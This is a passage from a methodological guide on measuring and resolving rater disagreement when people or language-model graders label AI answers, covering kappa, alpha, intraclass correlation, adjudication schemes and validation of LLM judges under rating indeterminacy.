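| Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B | 87% | −0.053 |
| GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B | 80% | −0.111 |

Nearly all the verdicts were fails. Llama passed one answer, and the other two graders passed three each. Those seven passes were for seven different answers, so agreement on "pass" was zero.

GPT-OSS and Qwen3 match the two raters in an example that Vach and Gerke use to argue against AC1. In the example, each rater gives the rare label to 10% of cases, but never to the same case as the other. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible when each uses the rare label that often. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76, which most readers would take for good agreement.

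Khandelwal treats a kappa near zero as a sign of lopsided labels, not as proof that the graders' verdicts are unrelated, and recommends also reporting the disagreement rate for each kind of task. The graders never disagreed on reasoning tasks, but disagreed on 13% of tool-use tasks and 33% of instruction-following tasks. This breakdown shows where the grading instructions need work, which a single coefficient cannot.

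Two problems make the study weak evidence about these graders. The percentages and kappas are consistent only with 30 verdicts, the size of an earlier pilot, not the 45 the paper reports. The sample also seems to include only the attempt on which each failure was confirmed. If so, it leaves out any answer that all three graders passed, which makes agreement on "pass" look worse than it was. Including the earlier attempts would give a fairer test.

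### Which measure suits which labels?

Cohen's kappa suits two raters and categories with no order, such as the engagement labels. Other kinds of rating need other measures.

| Ratings | Measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Several raters, or some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numeric scores | Intraclass correlation |
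| One category dominates | Kappa with per-category agreement; AC1 or PABAK as an extra |

**Weighted kappa** treats large disagreements as worse than small ones. On a stance scale from −2 to +2, ordinary kappa counts +1 against +2 as a full disagreement, the same as −2 against +2. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight, then compares the weighted total with the total expected by chance:

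weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

*Linear* weights equal the number of steps between two scores, and *quadratic* weights equal the square of that number. In an example in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a doctor and a health visitor rated the physical health of 366 people as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. All three figures came from the same ratings, so researchers should choose the weights before they see the data and name them in the report.

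Neither standard choice fits stance scores perfectly, because both count the step from 0 to +1 the same as the step from +1 to +2, although only the first step separates a neutral answer from one that takes a side. Researchers can give more weight to disagreements that cross this line.

**Krippendorff's alpha** works with any number of raters and doesn't require each of them to label every answer. It can also use different penalties for different disagreements, as Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, explain. The formula is

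alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two raters' labels for the same answer differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels would differ. In the first example, the raters disagreed on 8% of the answers. They gave 12 "position" labels and 188 "no position" labels in total, so two random labels would differ 11.3% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.113 = 0.29, the same as kappa to two decimals. Like kappa, it falls when one label is much more common than the other, and for the same reason. An answer with only one label doesn't count towards alpha, because there is no second label to compare it with.

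**The intraclass correlation** suits numeric scores, such as stance rated from 0 to 10. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ordinary correlation is a poor substitute because it ignores a constant difference between raters. Suppose one rater scores four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1, even though the second rater always scores 2 points higher.

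There are two main versions of the intraclass correlation. The *consistency* version also ignores the constant difference and gives 1 here. The *absolute agreement* version counts it and gives 0.77:

variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + error) = 6.67 / (6.67 + 2 + 0) = 0.77

Consistency is enough if every rater scores every answer and the researchers only want to rank the models, because a strict rater lowers all the scores equally. Absolute agreement is necessary if the score itself matters, or if different raters score different models, since a model could then come out 2 points higher just because it got the more generous rater.

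The intraclass correlation has its own version of the kappa paradox. If nearly all the answers score between 4 and 6, the scores vary little from answer to answer, and even small disagreements between raters will make the correlation low. Researchers should therefore also report the average difference between raters, in points.

### Dropping "unclear" answers inflates agreement

Raters tend to disagree most about answers that are hard to classify. If researchers drop every answer that either rater called unclear, the remaining answers are easier, so agreement usually rises.

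Excluding uncertain answers can raise agreement figures without making anyone's replies more consistent. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives data on 94 children who were asked, once in a questionnaire and once in an interview, whether they had recently had a cough. They could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". The two replies matched for 73% of the children, with a kappa of 0.41. Removing the 10 children who said "don't know" at least once raises these figures to 81% and 0.48.

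Krippendorff's alpha can also leave out hard answers without readers noticing. If researchers enter "unclear" as a missing label, the calculation skips it. Researchers should instead count "unclear" as its own category in the main figure. They can add a second figure that excludes those answers, as long as they report how many they removed.

Dropped answers probably also explain part of the largest gap between raw agreement and kappa in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). The paper tested 21 language models as graders on three sets of tasks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The largest gap was on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts had chosen the better of two answers or called a tie. Each grader's raw agreement with the experts was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa, and the average gap was 38.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example,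 agreed 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511.

Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. But their raw agreement excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them. They report that the three labels were about equally common, which puts chance agreement near one third. A kappa of 0.511 then corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons (0.511 × 2/3 + 1/3). By this estimate, dropping the ties accounts for about half of Gemini's gap, and the correction for chance accounts for the other half.

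Evenly balanced labels lower chance agreement, as the two examples with 92% agreement show, although the paper says they raise it. On RewardBench, where each item has one better and one worse answer and no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points.

RewardBench also shows that the order of the answers can make kappa uninformative. The standard software always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is 0 for every grader, however accurate. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

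*Reliability without Validity* mainly recommends reporting a chance-corrected figure next to raw agreement, which is still sound advice. Both figures should cover the same answers, or readers can't tell what caused the difference between them.

### Consistent graders can still be biased

A grader can also agree with itself almost perfectly and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues had 17 of the graders repeat the same judgments three to five times. They also swapped the order of the two answers, since a fair grader should prefer the same answer in either position. They measured position bias as how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%.

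| Grader | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Position bias | Verdicts that changed when the order was swapped | Kappa with correct labels on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 0.578 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.4 points | 9.5% | 0.720 |

The first three columns of figures are for MT-Bench. The last column is for JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding.

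Qwen was the most consistent grader in the study but one of the least accurate on JudgeBench. Kimi was less consistent but far more accurate. A grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent and would also have the largest possible position bias.

High agreement on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee high agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but ranked 20th on JudgeBench. Part of the drop in rank may be noise, because the MT-Bench kappas were so close together that small differences changed the ranking. But its kappa fell from 0.465 to 0.283, while most other graders' kappas rose.

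### What counts as good agreement?

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis.

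Landis and Koch's scale works badly on the examples in this section. Agreement between two raters who are each right 95% of the time counts as "almost perfect" when half the answers take a position, but only "moderate" when 5% do. Researchers also label the same kappa differently. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "good" on a version of the scale that Bland prefers, and "moderate" in AdversaBench.

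Some papers apply labels such as "fair" and "almost perfect" to coefficients other than kappa, which makes the labels even less useful. *RupeeBias* (2026) reports PABAK for a check of translations that raters nearly always approved, and uses this scale to call the agreement "almost perfect". If raters agreed 92% of the time and found few positions, their agreement would be "fair" by kappa but "almost perfect" by PABAK or AC1. Vach and Gerke advise against using the scale for AC1 at all, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

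A stricter cut-off doesn't solve this problem if the coefficient ignores how common each label is. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) counts a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between an automated grader and people. With two categories, that means at least 85% agreement. If people gave the same label to 85% of the answers, a grader that always chose that label would pass.

Klaus Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha are more cautious. He recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. But even 0.80 can hide a serious difference between raters. Suppose two raters label 100 answers and disagree on 10:

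| | Disagreements go both ways | Disagreements all go one way |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "position" | 45 | 40 |
| Only rater 1 says "position" | 5 | 10 |
| Only rater 2 says "position" | 5 | 0 |
| Both say "no position" | 45 | 50 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Positions found by rater 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Positions found by rater 2 | 50% | 40% |

Alpha is also about 0.80 in both columns, but in the second the main result changes by 10 points depending on the rater. That would be a serious problem in a study that expects a 5-point difference between models and has a different rater score each model's answers. It would matter less if the models differed by 40 points.

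Kappa can be slightly higher when disagreements all go one way. If the 8 disagreements in the first example had done so, rater 1 would have found 10 positions and rater 2 only 2, and kappa would have been 0.31 instead of 0.29. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* attributes two paradoxes to Feinstein and Cicchetti, one about how balanced the labels are and one about whether the raters use them equally often. This increase is a mild case of the second.

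A threshold is therefore useful mainly as a prompt to look more closely. Agreement below it probably means the codebook needs work, but when agreement is above it, researchers still need to check whether the remaining disagreements could change their conclusion.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of one rater's labels against the other's, including "unclear" and refusals. Readers can use it to calculate any two-rater coefficient, see how common each label was, and check whether one rater used a label more often than the other. With several raters, researchers can publish a table for each pair, or the labels themselves.

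Researchers should report percent agreement, one chance-corrected coefficient and agreement for each category. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and adding at least one other as a check. This prevents researchers from calculating several coefficients and reporting only the highest.

Each coefficient also needs an interval. Bland gives an approximate standard error for kappa with two raters, where *n* is the number of answers that both raters labeled:

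standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / *n*] / (1 − chance agreement)

In the first example, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) / 0.1128 = 0.24. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.18 to 0.76, which covers everything from "poor" to "substantial" agreement. In the example with half positions, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95.

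The formula is rough when a label is rare. A common alternative is the *bootstrap*, which recalculates the coefficient on many random resamples of the answers and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) uses it for agreement among four sets of ratings. If several answers come from the same question, researchers should resample whole questions, because those answers are probably similar and each adds less independent evidence.

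Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many labeled answers. When few answers take a position, it is more efficient to have both raters label extra answers that probably do, perhaps chosen by an automated grader. This tests the rare label better, but it also raises kappa, because the labels are more balanced than in the full set. Researchers should therefore report agreement on this enriched sample separately and use a random sample to estimate agreement for the whole study.

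For the first example, a short report could read: "Two raters independently labeled 100 randomly chosen answers. Each found 6 that took a position, but they agreed on only 2. Overall agreement was 92%, and kappa was 0.29 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.76)." These figures show that the model seldom took a position, and that the ratings are too unreliable to identify which answers did.

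## What should be done when raters disagree?

Researchers should find out what caused a disagreement before they settle it, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Most disagreements about open-ended answers have one of four causes.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One rater missed "so yes, on balance" at the end of a long answer | Correct the label and leave the codebook alone |
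| Unclear rule | The codebook doesn't say whether answer B, the hedged yes, takes a position | Add a rule and re-rate every answer it affects |
| Missing context | The answer is just "Yes", and raters can't see the question | Show raters the question or the earlier conversation |
| Real ambiguity | "There is a strong case for compulsory voting" could endorse the policy or only report an argument | Record that both labels are reasonable |

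It is easier to tell why raters disagreed if they note the words and the rule they based each label on. If two raters point to different sentences, one of them probably overlooked something. If they point to the same sentence but cite different rules, the codebook is unclear. If they apply the same rule to the same sentence and still disagree, the answer is probably ambiguous.

Raters can also give a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score, as in *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023). Suppose one rater accepts stance scores from 7 to 9 and another accepts 2 to 4. Both are fairly sure, so they probably interpret the rules differently. If both accept anything from 3 to 8, the answer itself is unclear, and more context may help.

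### A worked scheme from medicine

*Adjudication* is any procedure that settles the final label when raters disagree. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) used an expert adjudicator to create *reference labels*, which researchers treat as correct when they check a grader or another AI system. Two oncologists independently answered each of 500 questions about the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They could abstain if the records didn't clearly support an answer.

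- **Both gave the same answer (326 questions):** it became the reference label without further review.
- **They gave different answers, or only one abstained (145):** a senior hematologist, a specialist in blood diseases, decided. The hematologist also abstained on two of these, which the researchers then excluded.
- **Both abstained (29):** the researchers excluded the question.

The hematologist saw both answers side by side, with the oncologists' evidence and comments, and could choose either answer or write a new one. If one oncologist had abstained, the hematologist checked the other's answer instead of accepting it automatically. The hematologist also recorded the type of each disagreement. The last column below gives a possible equivalent for opinion studies.

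| Kind of disagreement | Share of the 143 settled | Equivalent when scoring opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers meant the same | 39.2% | Two codebook labels overlap |
| One had an error that wouldn't affect treatment | 36.4% | "Full yes" or "partial yes", when the study reports only yes or no |
| The answers had different consequences for treatment | 8.4% | Yes or no, or a position or none |
| The question or evidence was ambiguous | 7.0% | The answer supports two readings |
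| Both were correct but differed in detail | 3.5% | "Takes a position" or "takes a position with conditions" |
| One oncologist abstained | 5.6% | One rater chose "unclear" |

Only 12 of the 143 disagreements would have changed how doctors managed the patient. Opinion researchers can similarly spend the most time on disagreements that could change their study's result.

The abstention rules need adapting for opinions. All 31 exclusions came from the 300 harder questions rather than the 200 simplest, so they made the test easier. If neither rater can place an answer, researchers should keep it in the results as unclassifiable, separate from "no position".

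The main weakness of using a single adjudicator is that one person's mistakes become the reference labels. The hematologist in this study had also drafted the questions, and nobody independently reviewed the adjudication. When the researchers later examined 115 answers on which their AI system differed from the reference labels, the hematologist found that 11 of the labels were wrong. More labels may be wrong, because the researchers checked only answers where the two differed.

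The adjudicator in an opinion study is often the person who wrote the codebook, and needs blinding as much as the raters do. Researchers should also hide which rater chose which label, so that a senior colleague's label doesn't get extra weight.

### Majority vote or a third rater

In a majority vote, three or more raters label every answer and the most common label wins. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveyed papers that introduced text datasets. Of those with labels to adjudicate, 34% used majority voting, 14% had someone decide by hand, and 46% didn't report their method.

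Majority voting is good at removing careless errors. If three raters are each right on 90% of yes/no labels and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on 97.2%. Researchers can get the same result with fewer labels by giving a third rater only the answers on which the first two disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two matching ones. The first two raters would disagree on 18 of every 100 answers, so researchers would need 218 labels instead of 300.

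That calculation is optimistic, because disputed answers are usually harder than average. If the third rater is right on only 60% of them, the final error rate rises from 2.8% to 8.2%. Voting also fails when most raters misread an answer in the same way. *Cicero* (2019), a study of crowd workers, notes that this often happens on the hardest problems. With more than two labels, there may be no majority.

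The third rater should not see the first two labels or know that the answers are disputed. Mixing in some answers on which the first two raters agreed helps to hide the disagreement, and it also tests labels that would otherwise go unchecked.

### Weighting raters by their errors

Majority voting gives every rater an equal say, even if one is much more accurate than the others. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates and the likely true labels together:

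1. Start with the majority label for each answer as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional labels, and estimate how often that rater gives each label to each kind of answer.
3. Use those rates, and the estimated share of each kind of answer, to calculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

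Suppose three raters label 2,000 answers, of which 1,000 really take a position. Rater 1 recognizes 90% of the positions, while raters 2 and 3 recognize only 60%, perhaps because they overlook hedged ones. Each rater also sees a position in 10% of the answers that don't take one. If the raters make their mistakes independently, the expected labels are as follows:

| Rater 1 | Raters 2 and 3 | Answers | Majority label | Dawid-Skene probability of a position |
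|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Both say position | 325 | Position | 99.7% |
| Position | One says position | 450 | Position | 96% |
| Position | Neither says position | 225 | No position | 64% |
| No position | Both say position | 45 | Position | 80% |
| No position | One says position | 210 | No position | 23% |
| No position | Neither says position | 745 | No position | 2% |

The two methods differ on the 225 answers where only rater 1 saw a position. Among the 1,000 answers that take a position, we would expect this pattern 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 144 times. Among the 1,000 that don't, we would expect it 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 times. The probability that an answer with this pattern takes a position is therefore 144 / 225, or 64%, even though two of the three raters saw none.

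Majority voting would give an estimate of 41% for the share of answers that take a position, while the Dawid-Skene estimate is the correct 50%. Choosing the more probable label for each answer also reduces the share of wrong labels from 11.8% to about 8.7%.

The method doesn't require the true labels, because the pattern of agreement between raters is evidence of their accuracy. Here, raters 2 and 3 each agree with rater 1 on 70% of answers but with each other on only 67%. This suggests that rater 1 is the most accurate, provided the raters make their mistakes independently.

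This assumption is the method's main weakness. If raters 2 and 3 both believe that a hedged yes never counts as a position, they will agree with each other more than with rater 1, and the method may treat rater 1 as the inaccurate one. The method also assumes that each answer has one true label. Two raters giving yes/no labels are not enough, because their table of labels contains only three independent numbers and the method has to estimate five. That rules it out for many opinion studies. Only about 1% of the papers that Klie and colleagues examined used a method of this kind.

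### What can discussion resolve?

Discussion can help a lot when a question has a correct answer. In *Cicero*, crowd workers argued in real time about whether a sentence stated a particular fact, such as where someone lived. Their average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points under earlier systems that showed workers general justifications without a real exchange. *Cicero* also reports that accuracy on a word-association game rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The workers had first been trained to argue, so untrained raters may gain less.

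Discussion is less likely to settle a disagreement about meaning. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks: judging whether product reviews were sarcastic, and judging whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a place. They formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each case in two rounds of text chat, and then each member privately chose a label or "irresolvable".

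The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. The odds of resolution were almost 90% lower when the whole group called the case subjective than when nobody did. They were about three-quarters lower when the whole group blamed a vague definition, and about the same when it blamed contradictory evidence. These differences may be exaggerated, because workers named the cause after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

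For opinion ratings, this suggests that raters should discuss slips first, since one rater can show the other an overlooked sentence. Many workers in the study said this kind of evidence had settled their case. Discussion probably won't settle whether a hedged yes counts as a position if the codebook has no rule for it. Answer F, which both supports and opposes compulsory voting, contains the kind of contradictory evidence that made agreement less likely in the study.

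Groups also resolved more cases when one member wrote much more than another. The person who wrote most may have had the best argument, or the others may have given in, so consensus doesn't prove that the label is right. The payment scheme may have added to the pressure to agree, because workers could earn a bonus only if the whole group agreed.

Discussion can also shift a study's main result. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, panels of radiologists settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. In one of the study's two arms, the number of X-rays they judged to show a finding rose by between 8% and 66% for every finding except edema (excess fluid), which fell by 6%. Many of the changes may have been corrections. But discussion could also raise the number of AI answers judged to state an opinion if one rater can always point to a phrase that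 might be a commitment, while the other can only say that it isn't one. Researchers should therefore publish the share of answers given each label before and after discussion.

Several features of the study by Schaekermann and colleagues reduce the risk that a confident or senior rater will win out. Workers highlighted their evidence before talking, used pseudonyms, voted privately at the end and could leave a case unresolved. Two colleagues who know each other can't be anonymous, but they can write down their reasons before talking and vote separately afterwards.

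It also helps to count how often each rater's label becomes the final one. If 34 of 40 discussions end with the senior rater's label, that rater may be more accurate or simply more persuasive. To find out, the researchers can ask someone outside the discussion to label those 40 answers blind.

### Does a revised codebook solve the problem?

If raters disagree because a rule is unclear or missing, settling the score for one answer doesn't fix the problem for similar answers. After fixing the rule, researchers should re-rate the answers, including those the raters agreed on, and then measure agreement on new answers.

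Chen and Zhang tested whether guidelines that come out of discussion help other raters. The two tasks were judging how similar two words are and how toxic an online comment is. Small groups discussed items and proposed general guidelines, which new raters then used. For the 10% of items with the most disagreement, disagreement fell by 22.2% in the word-similarity task and 11.2% in the toxicity task.

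That evidence is limited because each task had 50 items, so the top 10% was only five. Items chosen for extreme disagreement also tend to show less disagreement when new people rate them, even if nothing else changes. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since giving raters more context instead of guidelines did not significantly reduce disagreement on the same items. More context did reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, by 21.4% and 25.7%. These results support using guidelines to reduce disagreement and context to reduce ambiguity.

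Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect, and average disagreement rose slightly. One guideline was "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic", but raters can still disagree about what is condescending. A rule such as "count hedged answers as positions if they commit to a side" could have the same problem unless the codebook gives examples of committing to a side.

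In Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, agreement rose much more dramatically. The researchers asked five language models factual questions, some of them with essential information missing. Two of the authors rated the replies, and both rated a shared set of 600. One of their scales recorded how much doubt a reply expressed:

- **Hedged:** the reply uses words such as "I think" or "might".
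- **Qualified:** the reply uses words such as "likely" or "generally", or is a plain statement.
- **Assertive:** the reply uses words such as "definitely".

On this scale, the raters' kappa was only 0.498. They re-read the definitions and scored the replies again, as their plan allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0, which means they agreed on all 359 replies. The first figure may have been low because a plain statement counts as qualified, although many people would call it assertive.

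The second figure shows that these two raters could apply the definitions identically to replies they had already scored. It doesn't measure how well a new rater would do, or how well the same two would agree on new replies. They may have remembered difficult cases, and the paper doesn't report whether they discussed any.

The first figure is a better guide for anyone who wants to reuse the codebook, because it shows how well two people who knew the study agreed when they first applied the definitions. If the paper had reported only 1.0, readers would have thought the scale was easy to use. Researchers should report both figures and explain what happened between them. Moll and colleagues also report agreement before adjudication, with kappas from 0.69 for the simplest questions to 0.57 for the hardest.

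Perfect agreement also doesn't show that the definitions are right. Sadi and colleagues found that 75.3% of wrong answers were unhedged, but they classed answers containing "likely" as qualified, not hedged. They acknowledge that the unhedged answers therefore include some that express mild doubt.

### What does adjudication miss?

Adjudication normally covers only the answers on which raters disagree. Suppose two raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes/no labels:

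- They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers.
- They disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.
- They are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Even a perfect adjudicator would leave that 1% wrong, because the two raters chose the same wrong label and only disagreements go to the adjudicator. The percentage rises if both raters misread things in the same way, as happened in *Wrong with Confidence*.

Under that study's codebook, a reply that only asks for missing information counts as abstaining, but both raters marked such replies as incorrect. They agreed on 111 of the 120 factual replies they both scored, with a kappa of 0.853, but at least 19 of those 111 shared labels (17%) were wrong. Adjudicating the nine disagreements would not have corrected any of these shared errors.

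The researchers found the mistake when they compared the labels with the codebook's categories before the final analysis. With help from an AI system, they reviewed 468 replies with wording typical of a refusal or a request for clarification, and changed 247 labels. One of the study's main findings depends on this correction, namely that models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the questions with missing information. Before the correction, only one reply to those questions counted as abstaining, and it had hit a length limit. Without the correction, the error rate on those questions would have been roughly two-thirds instead of 52.0%.

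Repeating an analysis with each rater's labels separately helps show whether disagreements affect the result, but it can't reveal mistakes the raters share. When Sadi and colleagues used the second rater's labels for the shared replies, the error rate for questions with missing information was 50.7%, close to the main result. The two figures would have been similarly close if a mistake both raters made had not been corrected.

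Many studies never recheck labels that raters agreed on. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* re-examined 24 conversations in which two raters had reached different overall verdicts on an AI assistant. Of the 96 scored tasks in these conversations, the researchers adjudicated only the 61 that the raters had scored differently. This saved time, but any mistakes the raters shared on the other 35 stayed in the results.

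Researchers can first count how often raters used each label. If a category is almost empty although many answers contain phrases typical of it, the raters have probably misread a rule. In an opinion study, researchers could search for "as an AI" and read the matching answers that both raters labeled as positions. Some of those labels will be correct, since many models give a disclaimer and then a view.

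A second check is to have someone re-rate a sample of the answers that raters agreed on, without seeing the original labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Dental Chart Image Interpretation* used a similar check. Two adjudicators reviewed 30 answers already classed as correct, chosen from those whose wording differed most from the reference answer, and found no clinically consequential errors. But finding no errors in a random sample of 30 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require a sample of about 300 with no errors.

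## What if more than one label is defensible?

Some answers still have no single correct label after raters have corrected their mistakes and researchers have clarified the codebook. One example is "There is a strong case for compulsory voting, though the objections are serious." One careful reader sees this as a hedged yes, another as a summary of the debate, and nothing in the text shows which is right.

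An answer has *rating indeterminacy* when more than one label for it is defensible. A workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, describes two causes. A task can be ambiguous because it leaves out context that raters need, or vague because it relies on a poorly defined concept. "Endorses the policy" is vague until the codebook specifies whether calling the case for the policy "a strong case" is enough, and a codebook can't cover every such phrase.

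### Asking for every reasonable label

Researchers who check an automated grader against human raters normally use *forced choice*, which allows each rater one label per answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that this can make a good grader look bad. They propose asking each rater for a *response set*, all the labels the rater considers reasonable.

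Suppose ten raters judge whether the "strong case" answer endorses compulsory voting:

| Labels the rater considers reasonable | Raters | Label when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Only yes | 2 | Yes |
| Only no | 2 | No |
| Both | 6 | No |

The six raters who accept both labels choose "no" when forced, perhaps because "yes" feels like the stronger claim. The vote is 8 to 2, so "no" becomes the reference label. A grader that outputs "yes" is marked wrong, even though eight of the ten raters consider "yes" reasonable.

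The vote also makes the answer look clearer than it is. A reader who sees 8 to 2 will assume most raters rejected "yes", but only two did.

### How a considered reading becomes a recorded label

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), models this process in three steps:

1. **Considered reading.** Each rater has a response set that they would give consistently if they worked carefully.
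2. **Error.** Some raters overlook a reasonable label or accept an unreasonable one, so the response set they record can differ from their considered one.
3. **Forced choice.** Raters who accept several labels have to pick one.

In symbols, the forced-choice results are

*O* = *F*(*Eθ*)

where *θ* (theta) is the share of raters with each considered response set, *E* contains the chances of each kind of error, and *F* contains the chances of picking each label from each response set.

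In the example, *θ* is 20% only yes, 20% only no and 60% both. Suppose one of the six raters who would accept both overlooks the case for "yes" and records only "no". The recorded response sets are then 20% only yes, 30% only no and 50% both. If everyone who accepts both picks "no" when forced to choose, the result is 20% yes and 80% no. If they each toss a coin instead, the expected result is 45% yes and 55% no.

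Researchers can't recover the raters' response sets from forced choices alone. An 8 to 2 vote for "no" could come from the ten raters in the table, 80% of whom accept "yes", or from eight who accept only "no" and two who accept only "yes". Recruiting more raters wouldn't help, because forced choice gives one number (the share who chose "yes") for two unknowns (the share who accept only "yes" and the share who accept both). Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, researchers can recover the response sets only if the task has a separate option for each possible set.

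The model assumes that all raters have the same error rates and the same habits when choosing between reasonable labels. Real raters probably differ, since some will choose "no position" whenever they have any doubt.

### Which grader is better?

The choice of measure can decide which grader looks best. Suppose we run two graders many times on the "strong case" answer:

| | Accept "yes" | Accept "no" | Choose "yes" when forced |
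|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Grader P | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Grader Q | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Grader P reads the answer much as people do but picks "yes" when it accepts both labels. Grader Q rarely notices that "yes" is reasonable. Four measures compare them differently:

| Measure | Grader P | Grader Q | Better grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its usual label match the majority's? | No | Yes | Q |
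| Distance between the forced-choice percentages (KL divergence) | 0.83 | 0.04 | Q |
| Do at least half the raters accept its usual label? | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Squared error on the response sets | 0.01 | 0.50 | P |

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is 0 when they are identical. It uses the full split of votes instead of only the winner, but it still favors Q because the votes come from forced choices.

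The squared error compares the share accepting each label. For P it is (0.8 − 0.8)² + (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and for Q it is (0.1 − 0.8)² + (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.50. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this measure.

The difference can affect a study's main result. Suppose the researchers count an answer as an endorsement if at least half of raters accept "yes". The ten raters and Grader P would count this answer, but Grader Q would not. If a target model often writes such answers, Q will count far fewer endorsements than people would.

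### What did the experiments find?

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as graders on 11 real rating tasks. Standard validation, which relies on forced choice, selected graders that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In an example from the code notes for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the standard method ranked the best grader, o3-Mini, only fourth.

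The earlier version, which had eight models, describes the design in more detail. The tasks included judging whether comments were toxic, whether summaries were fluent or factually consistent, and whether one sentence followed from another. Each model rated every item ten times with forced-choice instructions and ten times with response-set instructions. The researchers then measured how well the models decided which outputs to block and how well they estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Estimating a share is closer to an opinion study, where the result is often the share of answers that take a position.

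The models differed greatly in how they handled items with several reasonable labels. The researchers estimated how often a grader that chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. With differences this large, the models can't all have resolved such items the way people do.

On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one version of KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error. On another task, the grader with the best Cohen's kappa was also best at estimating the share, so standard validation doesn't always select the wrong grader.

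The main weakness is that nobody collected response sets from people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated which labels people would have accepted, using the range of habits they had found in the models. They also assumed that people who chose the positive label would never have accepted the negative one. The experiments therefore show how much harm forced choice could do if people have such habits, but not how common those habits are. None of the tasks involved political or moral stance, where hedged answers might cause more or less indeterminacy.

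### What if the budget allows few response sets?

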